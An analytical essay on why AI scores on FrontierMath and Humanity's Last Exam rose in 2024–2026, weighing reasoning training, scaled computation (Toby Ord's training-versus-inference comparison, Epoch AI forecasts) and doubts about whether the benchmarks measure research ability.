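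Pre-training still improved models. tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, to estimate how much performance should improve with pre-training compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. On this account, developers kept most of their models smaller than GPT-4 because other stages of training offered larger gains for less money. This version of the case for the new method is easier to defend, because it requires only that reasoning training raised scores much more cheaply than further pre-training would have.

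Models could also improve without reasoning training or greater size. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI data analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the informal name for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a smaller model from Anthropic. Neither model was a reasoning model, so Anthropic must have gained its advantage in some other way, perhaps through better training data.

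OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to how little compute the new method needs. Developers used to put about 100 times as much compute into pre-training as into all the training that followed. At that ratio, tripling the later training adds only 2% to the total, while tripling pre-training nearly triples it. Epoch AI estimates that, with the new reasoning techniques, tripling the later training helped at least as much as tripling pre-training.

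Epoch AI also estimates that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute (a compute-equivalent gain of ten). In its example, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while the cost of later training stays at $2 million. GPT-5 later scored more than twice as high as the released version of o3 on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3.

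Epoch AI argues that OpenAI applied the method to a smaller model, rather than to GPT-4.5 or an even larger one, because the company was short of time. It was under pressure from rivals, and reasoning training requires good training problems and many experiments, which run more slowly on a large model. The choice of a smaller model therefore doesn't show that a larger one would have gained less from the method.

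The estimates behind this argument are rough. Epoch AI based its estimate of the tenfold saving on limited data and notes that the saving varies between benchmarks. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 also covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Working out how to apply the new method well may have taken a lot of compute, even though applying it took little.

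Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing the compute used for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. Although reasoning training began as a new method, a hundredfold increase in its compute is a change of scale. The small amount of compute used in the early runs is therefore good evidence about how the rise began, but weaker evidence about the models of late 2025.

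### Whether progress sped up

Comparisons between a few models can mislead because any two models differ in many ways. If reasoning training mattered as much as its advocates think, the pace of progress across many models should also have changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change in four measures. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The second was the time horizon used by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The third was an index of mathematics benchmarks, including all the FrontierMath tiers, and the fourth was an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning programming tasks.

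The mathematics index puts easy and hard tests on one scale by giving each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. It sets the probability of a correct answer at σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Epoch AI estimated θ, a and b from the results on individual questions, so a model's ability score depends on which problems it solved as well as how many.

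Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning steady progress. Another allowed the line to change direction once, at a date chosen to fit the data, if the better fit justified the extra complexity. A third used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five allowed progress to speed up gradually, by various amounts. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early results, used it to predict later ones, then added one more result and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, which guards against choosing a complicated curve that fits past results but predicts new ones poorly.

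Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the pair of separate lines predicted them best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, the single straight line did best. The main findings held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models or only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

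The success of the two-line model is some evidence that the kind of AI model matters, not just its release date. But the evidence is not strong, because several of the gradually accelerating curves also did well on individual measures. Developers also made several changes within the same few months, which is a harder problem for the view that a new training method caused the rise. They used more reinforcement learning, their models began to produce long chains of thought, and inference compute grew. Epoch AI acknowledges that its division into reasoning and non-reasoning models cannot separate the effects of these changes.

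WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which would explain the steady trend on WeirdML V2. That would support the view that the new training method caused the rise, since progress would have accelerated only where developers applied it. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, so the study is more relevant to FrontierMath than to the many HLE questions in other subjects.

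### The need for a strong base model

DeepSeek first tried reasoning training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers became longer but repetitive. Large gains appeared only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters. One can therefore object that the method worked only because years of growth in pre-training had already produced models good enough to benefit from it.

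The formula for the advantage helps to explain why a base model has to be fairly good already. When every attempt at a question is wrong, the model learns nothing about how to solve it. If the model has a 15% chance of success on each attempt, 16 independent attempts will include at least one success about 93% of the time. If its chance is 1%, this falls to about 15%, so most questions that hard contribute nothing to training.

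In the *Nature* version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek's researchers (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) accept that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. They argue that developers need hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation for reinforcement learning to bring out that potential.

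A base model's training data may matter as well as its size. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, from which it could have learned some of its reasoning. To rule this out as a full explanation, Guo, Yang and colleagues also applied reasoning training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before o1. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. Reasoning training can therefore work without output from earlier reasoning models in the training data, and even on a 7-billion-parameter model if its pre-training suits the task.

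A small model can also learn from a large one. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on solutions from R1, and it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 47.0% after reinforcement learning of its own. This supports the objection, because someone first had to build the large model that wrote the solutions. It also suggests that reinforcement learning is not the only way to teach long chains of thought. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) mentions claims that other approaches work equally well. The case for a new method depends on training models to use long chains of thought productively, whichever algorithm is used.

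Supporters of the method view can grant that a strong base model was necessary. That would explain why reasoning training might have failed a few years earlier, but not why scores rose when they did. GPT-4.5 had ten times as much pre-training as GPT-4 and still scored about 5% on HLE without reasoning training, while DeepSeek's smallest models gained almost nothing from it. Each factor made the other more effective, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the rise. Supporters can still defend the narrower claim that good enough base models already existed by late 2024, and that reasoning training made far better use of them than earlier training did.

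## The case that more computation caused the rise

On the second view, reasoning training raised scores mainly by letting models use more computation. It taught them to make good use of chains of thought many times longer than a chat model's, and developers then ran those longer chains on every question. Developers also scaled up the training itself, from a very small start, by about a factor of ten at a time. Reasoning training took little computation, which seems to favour the view that a new method caused the rise, but such a method may still raise scores mainly by letting models use much more computation when they answer. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has made the case for computation in the most detail, partly from a comparison of two Anthropic models in which longer chains accounted for most of the gain.

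### What ten times as many tokens buys

Much of the argument rests on two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. One plots o1's pass@1 on AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against inference compute. The points in each lie close to a straight line. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, however, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. For inference, the line means that

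score ≈ a + b · log₁₀(tokens),

where b is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens adds. On o1's chart, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% as inference compute grew a hundredfold, so b is about 30.

Suppose a model with this slope scores 20% when it spends 5,000 tokens on each question. It would score 50% with 50,000 tokens and 80% with 500,000. Each further point takes about 8% more tokens, which is about 400 extra tokens per question when the score is 20% and about 40,000 when it is 80%. The straight line only works in the middle of the range, since scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

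Ord found about the same slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. For some other combinations of model and test, the slope was flatter or scores levelled off below 80%.

The evidence from HLE is harder to interpret. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* sorts the responses of several reasoning models by length. Accuracy rises with the logarithm of the token count up to 16,384 tokens, then falls. The organisers conclude that a larger reasoning budget is not always better. But models tend to write most on the questions they find hardest, so the difficulty of the questions, rather than the extra thinking, may explain why the longest responses are less accurate. The rising part of the curve is also weak evidence, because it compares different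 questions rather than the same questions on different budgets.

On FrontierMath, GPT-5's score at the medium setting rose only 4 points, from 25% to 29%, when Epoch AI allowed it ten times as many tokens, far less than the 30 points that o1's slope would suggest. But a higher limit only helps on problems where the model would otherwise have run out of tokens, so GPT-5 may have used far fewer than ten times as many.

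The differences between versions of GPT-5.2 are larger. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.2 at its highest ordinary setting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. OpenAI describes an earlier Pro model, o3-pro, as a version of o3 designed to think longer, so extra inference compute probably explains much of the gap. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.2 scored about 27% at low effort in Epoch AI's test, and the Thinking version scored 40.3% in OpenAI's own test. This second gap is weaker evidence because the testers differed as well as the settings.

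Brute force also produces a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Ord's essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) compares o1's chart with *Large Language Monkeys*, an experiment in which researchers ran ordinary models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best solution. That experiment's curve also looked fairly straight between 20% and 80%. The shape of o1's curve therefore cannot show that o1 uses computation better than a model that just tries repeatedly.

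Other figures in OpenAI's announcement suggest that models need reasoning training to gain much from extra computation. When OpenAI took the majority answer from 64 attempts at each AIME problem, GPT-4o's score rose from 9.3% to 13.4%, and that of o1-preview, an early version of o1, rose from 44.6% to 56.7%. These are small gains for 64 times as much computation. DeepSeek also found small gains when it took majority answers from GPT-4o. At the rate o1's score rose with computation, a tenfold increase would have added about 30 points. If so, supporters of the computation view have to accept that the training method was necessary, much as supporters of the method view have to accept that a strong base model was.

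### Ord's comparison of training and inference

Reasoning models use more computation both during reinforcement learning and when they answer questions, which is called inference. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compared the gains from each. On OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore added roughly 15 points, about half the gain from inference compute.

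Because the slope is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, a developer has to multiply reinforcement learning compute by about k² to match the gain from multiplying inference compute by k. Ten times as much reinforcement learning compute gives about the same gain as three times as many tokens per question, and matching a hundredfold rise in inference compute takes about a 10,000-fold rise in reinforcement learning compute.

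Ord checked this rule against a chart from the launch of o3. The chart covers a 1,000-fold increase in training compute for o1 and a further tenfold increase for o3. Over that range, accuracy on a version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%, a gain of 62 points, which is close to the 60 that the rule predicts. Another chart plots the finished models' scores against the tokens they used. o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, as expected if o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning.

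Ord found a similar threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on two other tests, one of programming and one of science. This is weaker support, because OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received. Ord's rule implies that GPT-5 received ten times as much as o3, but that estimate assumes the rule and so cannot confirm it.

Epoch AI doubts the 10,000-fold figure. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), it objects that Ord read the slopes from a small number of points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord partly answers the complaint about missing numbers by citing a later version of the o1 chart that gives relative amounts of compute. Epoch AI's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that better training algorithms can change the slope. In one study, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1. That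 study used much less compute than o1 or o3, but it shows that the exchange rate between training and inference may not be a fixed property of reasoning models.

All of these training curves come from AIME or similar competitions. No developer has published one for FrontierMath, so it is unclear how many FrontierMath points a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would add. xAI published a similar chart for HLE when it launched Grok 4, but the compute axis had no values.

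Ord argues that developers relied on reinforcement learning, despite its poor scaling, because they were using almost no compute for it at first. Suppose that o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pre-training. Increasing this tenfold, to 10%, would raise total training compute by only about 9%, and the model would then need about a third as many tokens to reach a given score. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on this stage instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains.

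As the reinforcement learning stage grows, each tenfold increase in it requires a larger proportional increase in total training compute. Once the stage uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. In November 2025, Ord estimated that developers had already scaled reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. He thought they could scale it by another factor of ten or a hundred before they ran out of gains that required so little extra compute.

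### How quickly developers added computation

OpenAI (2025) said on releasing o3 that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that the training figure almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning alone, because OpenAI's chart shows early versions of o1 scoring around 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little total training compute would do very badly on such problems.

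OpenAI therefore used extra computation in both training and testing, including the heavy test settings that Mark Chen mentioned, to reach the December 2024 score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. Computation was not the only change, because OpenAI also trained the released o3 to decide when to use tools such as Python and web search. OpenAI reported that o3 did better than o1 at the same cost and response time, so the improvement did not depend entirely on spending more per question. Ord's rule would predict some improvement of this kind from the additional training compute alone.

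xAI went furthest in 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, with more than ten times as much compute as before. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the tenfold comparison is with the reinforcement learning for Grok 3. At the launch, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, put it more grandly, saying that Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2, with a factor of ten at each generation, according to R&D World. It is hard to square this with a tenfold rise in reinforcement learning alone. If that stage grew from a tenth of pre-training to the same size, and pre-training did not grow, total training compute would have risen only about 1.8 times between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

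xAI's HLE chart shows accuracy on the text questions rising as training went on, with separate results for the model without tools, with tools and with extra inference compute. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that more reinforcement learning raised scores on one of the two tests. But xAI also expanded its training questions from mainly mathematics and programming to many more subjects, which should help on an exam as broad as HLE. It credits new infrastructure and algorithms with a sixfold gain in training efficiency, too, so Grok 4 was not simply Grok 3 with ten times the budget.

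Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several agents on a question in parallel, scored 50.7% on the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *ReThinker* reports about half that score for the ordinary Grok 4. But Heavy also had Python and web search, so parallel computation may account for only part of the difference.

Grok 4's FrontierMath results show little sign that xAI's spending helped. R&D World also reported that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, said Grok 4 had ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as any rival. Yet Grok 4 scored only 2% on Tier 4 in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. The 2% is too uncertain to show that the extra training was useless, but it suggests that reinforcement learning compute poorly predicts how different companies' models will rank.

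### The forecast of a slowdown

If computation caused the rise, scores should have risen more slowly once computation grew more slowly. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that growth in the computation used for reasoning training would slow, perhaps within a year. That computation had grown tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3, a rate of a thousandfold a year. The total computation used to train leading models was growing only about fourfold a year, so reasoning training could keep its faster pace only while it remained a small part of that total.

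Epoch AI did not know how much compute o1 or o3 had used, so it took DeepSeek-R1 as a guide. It estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while the largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶, at least 170 times as many. If compute for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the largest runs in seven to eleven months. After that it could grow only about fourfold a year, which at Ord's slope would add 9 points a year on a test like AIME, compared with 45 at the earlier pace.

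Epoch AI thought progress in reasoning models might slow as well, but was less sure of this. A shortage of suitable training problems could stop the growth in compute earlier. But if better data and algorithms had caused most of the gains so far, progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed.

The compute part of the forecast held up well for xAI, which said only two months later that it had reached pre-training scale. Other companies published too little to check. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point but had not reached it. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis, that the labs were still focused on adding compute to reinforcement learning and that this was producing major gains. At most companies, the slowdown in compute growth may therefore have come later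 than Epoch AI expected, if it came at all.

The rise in scores on these two tests did not slow down. In Epoch AI's tests of Tiers 1–3, the best score went from 29% in October 2025 to 50% in the first half of 2026. The rise on Tier 4 is clearer because the corrected version (v2) allows a direct comparison. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists a Tier 4 (v2) score of 32% for that model, which was released in December 2025, and a best score of 100% for any model. That improvement came within a year of GPT-5.2's release.

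This is hard to explain if rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute was the only cause. Either that growth continued for longer than Epoch AI predicted, or something else kept scores rising, such as better methods, larger base models or more inference compute. The companies have published too little to tell these explanations apart. The continued rise does not refute Ord, who expected a further jump or two and thought later progress would depend on inference.

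### Cost compared with a person's

If models now use far more tokens, this may be partly because they can do larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this point in reply to Ord. A person who takes on a task twice as long also does about twice as much work, but is not working less efficiently. Redwood Research therefore proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of the cost of having a person do the same task, and counting only gains that come from raising this fraction as inference scaling.

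A developer cannot raise the fraction forever, because there is little reason to use a model that costs as much as a person. But if a new model completes longer tasks at the same small fraction, developers can hope to repeat the gain. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was repeatable in this way, with some exceptions that probably include parts of the work behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they are not evidence that this happened.

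Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. If this covers the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the model used about 148,000 tokens per problem, or roughly 550,000 per problem solved. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each solution would cost about $5.50. A specialist who needed five hours at $60 an hour would cost $300, more than 50 times as much.

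By this measure, much of the rise in Epoch AI's own FrontierMath scores came at a small fraction of what human specialists would cost. The specialist's fee is based on success, and o4-mini probably solved the easier problems, so the true gap may be smaller. But even at several times its cost, the model would still be cheap compared with a specialist.

o3's launch results on ARC-AGI were very different. In its most expensive setting, o3 cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person could do for $3, according to Forethought. OpenAI has not published what it spent on the FrontierMath run that it presented at the same time. That score could therefore be a case of the costly kind of scaling even if later scores were not.

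Redwood's argument also applies less well to a fixed test than to a model's general abilities, because FrontierMath problems do not get larger when a new model arrives. A newer model may use more tokens because it finishes problems that its predecessor abandoned, which fits Redwood's account, or because it spends longer on problems that both can solve, which does not fit. Telling these explanations apart would require token counts for individual problems, which the published totals do not include.

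### The falling price of the same score

The price of a given score fell quickly, when it should have stayed about the same if more spending were the whole explanation. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2, released eight months after o4-mini, matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score of about 27% while running at its low setting and using about 5 million tokens. That is less than an eighth of the tokens o4-mini used. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the price of the score fell by a factor of about three. Across tests in general, Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of a given score falls by a factor of five to ten a year.

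(The 27% for o4-mini is well above the 15% to 19% that Epoch AI had measured in spring 2025. The higher token limit that Epoch AI introduced that November may explain the difference, in which case computation mattered for o4-mini's score too.)

Several of the causes Epoch AI lists are improvements in method. Developers train small models on the reasoning of larger ones and train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. They have also found ways to generate each token with less computation. Cheaper chips also contribute, but they lower the price of computation without reducing the amount a model needs. Epoch AI adds that small models trained on larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so the measured fall may overstate the real one.

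Supporters of the computation view reply that training compute can substitute for inference compute, so a model may need fewer tokens because its developer used more compute to train it. By Ord's rule, cutting the number of tokens to about an eighth would take roughly 70 times as much reinforcement learning. If the amount of reinforcement learning grew tenfold every four months, it would increase a hundredfold in the eight months between o4-mini and GPT-5.2. The fall in price would be clear evidence of better methods only if the two models had used similar amounts of training compute, and OpenAI has not published the figure for either.

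## The case that the scores say little about research ability

Some people who know the tests well doubt that a higher score means a better mathematician or scientist, as those debating method and computation assume. They think the scores of 2024 and 2025 showed how well models produce short, checkable answers, and that a model could get much better at this while remaining poor at research. They add that if a test's designers choose questions that current models fail, scores will rise almost whatever happens next.

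### Answers and proofs

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post from March 2025, started from a failed prediction. When OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25%, the post's author, a former silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), asked Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI what to make of it. Glazer was also shocked, and expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and easily win gold. o3 was not yet public, but o3-mini was, and it had scored 32% on FrontierMath with Python in OpenAI's own test, though only 11% in Epoch AI's. As far as the author knew, o3-mini could not solve any recent IMO problem.

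The model o3-mini also struggled with problems for schoolchildren. KöMaL is a Hungarian competition that sets new problems every month. In the KöMaL contest that suited it best, o3-mini solved about 40% of the five-point problems and very few of the six-point ones. The author judged this to be roughly the level of the best eighth-grader in Hungary.

One of the five-point problems is to determine whether a grasshopper can jump around the positive integers so that it lands on each of them exactly once and the lengths of its jumps also include each positive integer exactly once. It can, and one can build the route in stages. Suppose the grasshopper is at x, and m is the smallest number it has not visited. It jumps to some enormous number N and then back to m. These two jumps have different lengths, N − x and N − m, and both are longer than any earlier jump. Now let d be the smallest length it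 has not used. It jumps to an even larger number M and then to M + d. Repeating these four jumps forever reaches every number and uses every length, with no repeats.

Four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader solved this problem when KöMaL set it, but o3-mini got even the yes-or-no answer wrong every time. A reader of the post gave the problem to Google's Gemini. Its answer, after 20,000 tokens of reasoning, was that no such route exists and that the official solution is wrong. The argument depended on a false claim about how densely the visited numbers must fill the line.

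The grasshopper proof requires one idea and almost no calculation. The post's author thinks problems with numerical answers usually test other skills. On AIME, for example, the main idea is nearly always obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty is calculating correctly in about 12 minutes per problem. A numerical problem could take as much creativity as a proof, but the author, who had helped choose problems for such competitions, found creative ones surprisingly hard to write. The author therefore suspects that many FrontierMath problems need few ideas, despite their designers' efforts.

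The post points out that in OpenAI's test, o3-mini solved 28% of the problems in Tier 3, then the hardest tier, which is barely below its overall score. If the tiers matched what models find difficult, the gap should have been much larger. However, when Epoch AI tested o3-mini at its medium setting, the model did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3, so this evidence depends on whose results one uses.

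Because nearly all the problems are private, outsiders cannot check whether the author's suspicion is right. The author gives the example of a new model that scores 60%. It might have progressed only from an eighth-grader's level at proofs to a ninth-grader's. But if o3-mini had already solved most of the problems that need few ideas, the new model could be close to a researcher's level. Even the public problems received little scrutiny. Apparently nobody reported a mistake in one problem's formula for four months, although the author spotted it in five minutes.

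The person who wrote that problem replied to the post and broadly agreed with it. They explained that FrontierMath problems vary a lot in how easy the answer is to guess, and in whether they require deep knowledge of one area or some knowledge of several. That makes it hard to say what a score of 30%, 60% or 85% means. But they also called the grasshopper problem easy and very standard, which weakens the post's explanation. If o3-mini failed at a routine use of a well-known method, its failure is not good evidence that it lacked creativity in particular.

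Glazer replied that no member of the public could get o3-mini to perform as well as it had in OpenAI's high-scoring run, so the author had tested a weaker system than the one that scored 32%. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it also supports the complaint about secrecy, because outsiders could examine neither the problems nor the system that solved them. Glazer doubted that keeping FrontierMath private was worth the trouble of explaining the results to the public. For future projects, he suggested collecting perhaps 30 new problems a month, testing the models on them immediately and then publishing them.

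*IMProofBench* (September 2025) is a better test of the argument about proofs. Each of its research-level problems requires a detailed proof and comes with smaller questions that have definite answers. The models could search the web and use mathematical software. Grok 4 had the best score on the smaller questions, 52%, while GPT-5 did best on proofs, with a fully correct one for 22% of the problems. Some gap is natural, because a smaller question may cover only part of a problem and a proof can fail at any step. Even so, the best score for answers was more than twice the best score for proofs.

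The way developers trained reasoning models helps explain the gap. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for a correct final answer, not for a sound argument. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models were very good at tasks that are easy to verify, such as problems with a single correct number.

Models did get much better at proofs within months. In July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the IMO, enough for a gold medal, and Google DeepMind's Deep Think also reached gold. But Google had trained Deep Think for the task. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google trained it on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of high-quality solutions and some tips on approaching IMO problems. So Deep Think's gold medal does not show that a model that is good at numerical answers will become good at proofs without further help.

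### What a difficulty filter does to a score

HLE's organisers kept only questions that leading 2024 models had failed, so those models would have started near zero even if they could have answered many of the questions submitted. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that models A and B each take the same 1,000 questions. Each always answers 300 correctly, has an even chance on another 100 and always fails the remaining 600, so each scores about 35%. The 100 uncertain questions are the same for both models, but only 240 of the 300 certain ones are. If the organisers kept only the questions that A failed, about 650 would remain. On a second attempt at those, A would score about 4% and B about 13%.

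The organisers now remove every question that A answers correctly, which means its 300 certain questions and about 50 of the uncertain ones. That leaves 650. If A takes the test again, it gets about 25 of the 50 remaining uncertain questions right and scores 3.8%. B also gets about 25 of those right, plus the 60 questions that it can answer and A cannot, and scores 13%. B's score is now more than three times A's, although the two are equally good.

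The real filter used several models, which leaves fewer questions that a new model happens to know, so new models probably had a smaller advantage. Grok 2 was not in the filter and still scored low, which fits this. The filter's general lowering of scores was much larger than this advantage. Only about one in five of the contributors' attempts got past the filter, so the models could answer a large share of the questions contributors first thought of. After such a filter, almost any change in what models know raises the score, because they have very few correct answers to lose.

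The filter therefore made part of the first rise on HLE predictable, but it cannot explain much of the later rise. It also doesn't easily explain why o1 beat the chat models, since the filter lowered o1's score too.

Phan and colleagues chose to leave in questions that a model sometimes gets right by luck rather than filter more strictly, and they warn against treating small changes near zero as progress. They also say that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

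The launch results also gave reason to doubt that the models were ready for research. Their stated confidence typically exceeded their accuracy by about 80 percentage points for o3-mini and 89 for GPT-4o. Both models got nearly every question wrong but almost always reported high confidence, so a researcher could not have used that confidence to decide which answers to check.

### Measuring the rise in log-odds

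A rise from 2% to 25% looks smaller than one from 25% to 85%, but a model may have to improve just as much to achieve it. One way to compare them is to use the *log-odds* of a score p,

ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is the natural logarithm of the number of right answers for each wrong one. At 2% the odds are 1 to 49 and the log-odds are −3.89. At 25% they are 1 to 3 and −1.10, and at 85% they are 17 to 3 and +1.73. The two steps are therefore 2.79 and 2.83, or about 2.8 each. Either one multiplies the odds by 16 or 17.

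In the formula behind Epoch AI's mathematics index, equal gains in a model's ability add equal amounts to its log-odds of answering a given question correctly. Suppose that all the questions are equally hard and that a model's log-odds rise by 1 every few months, starting from −6. Its scores would be 0.2%, 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. They would barely change at first, and the later gains would look like a breakthrough, even though the model had improved at a constant rate.

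This *floor effect* weakens any argument that a sudden rise must have had a sudden cause. But it doesn't support the idea that the rise to 25% was trivial, since on this scale it was as large as the rise from 25% to 85%.

The calculation is approximate. On 300 problems, 2% is six correct answers, and a model with three would have started 0.7 lower in log-odds. Questions also differ in difficulty, so a percentage for the whole test does not follow the formula exactly. The log-odds scale is even less suitable for HLE because of the filter, which in the example above lowered model A's log-odds by 2.6 without making the model any worse.

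### How people and models solve FrontierMath problems

If FrontierMath measured research ability, people who can do research should score well on it. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT that gives some idea of whether they do. About 40 people took part, in eight teams of four or five. All had shown exceptional ability, for instance through a PhD or an excellent competition record, and most teams were a roughly even mix of undergraduates and subject experts. They had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could use the internet and write code, but not use generative AI.

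Epoch AI chose problems that needed relatively little background knowledge or that matched the participants' fields. Seven were general questions for strong undergraduates, and the other sixteen were from Tier 3. To encourage teams to attempt the Tier 3 problems, Epoch AI made each worth two points instead of one. Teams also earned bonus points for solving problems in different areas, and the first prize was $1,000.

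The human teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved five problems, or 22%, and at least one team also solved each of those five. Together the teams solved 35%, but counting a problem as solved if any team solved it favors people, just as pass@8 favors a model by counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. The average of 19% is probably too low, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects. Epoch AI thinks a fair human score on these problems is between 20% and 30%.

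The competition had a larger share of Tier 3 problems than the full benchmark. When Epoch AI adjusted for this, the human average rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. The same adjustment would give o4-mini about 37%, but it scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI therefore doubts the adjustment, and the adjusted human figures may also be too high.

The format also put people at a disadvantage. A team of four or five had less than one person-hour for each problem, though a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours or days. The competition measured how quickly capable people can produce answers, and many of them would have solved more given a week. In 2025, a score of around 20% could therefore come from a good mathematician short of time or from a model that had trouble with school-level proofs. Epoch AI itself cautions that FrontierMath questions do not directly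 represent mathematical research.

How a model reaches its answers may be more informative than how many it gets right. Glazer had the full chains of thought from the high-scoring o3-mini run. They were extremely long, and in them the model challenged its own reasoning, caught many of its errors and backtracked until it found an approach it was confident in. Glazer was also asking the problem writers for their opinions of them. The *Don't over-update* blogger, who had seen o3-mini go round in circles on competition problems, called this an interesting update and added a note to the post.

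The reasoning traces are evidence that o3-mini did not merely guess. Researchers, too, have to notice mistakes and abandon approaches that fail. But a model can correct itself well enough to reach the right number and still leave gaps that would invalidate a proof, so the traces do not settle whether the scores reflect research ability.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* attributes that model's 29% on Tiers 1–3 to a better ability to solve short-answer problems that require deep background knowledge and precise calculation. Two professional mathematicians found it generally helpful as a research assistant, about as good as the best models then available. Epoch AI also found that it had limited creativity and problems with citations. Google commissioned the evaluation, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. These findings suggest that by late 2025 the scores reflected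 abilities that are useful in research, but not the ability to do research alone.

### Proofs of new results in 2026

The best reply to the sceptics is that models with much higher scores later proved new results. Some of the most carefully controlled evidence comes from First Proof, a project that a group of mathematicians started in February 2026. *First Proof* (2026) criticises most mathematics benchmarks for using contest questions, which do not reflect how researchers work. The project instead uses questions from mathematicians' own research, which they have answered without yet publishing the answers.

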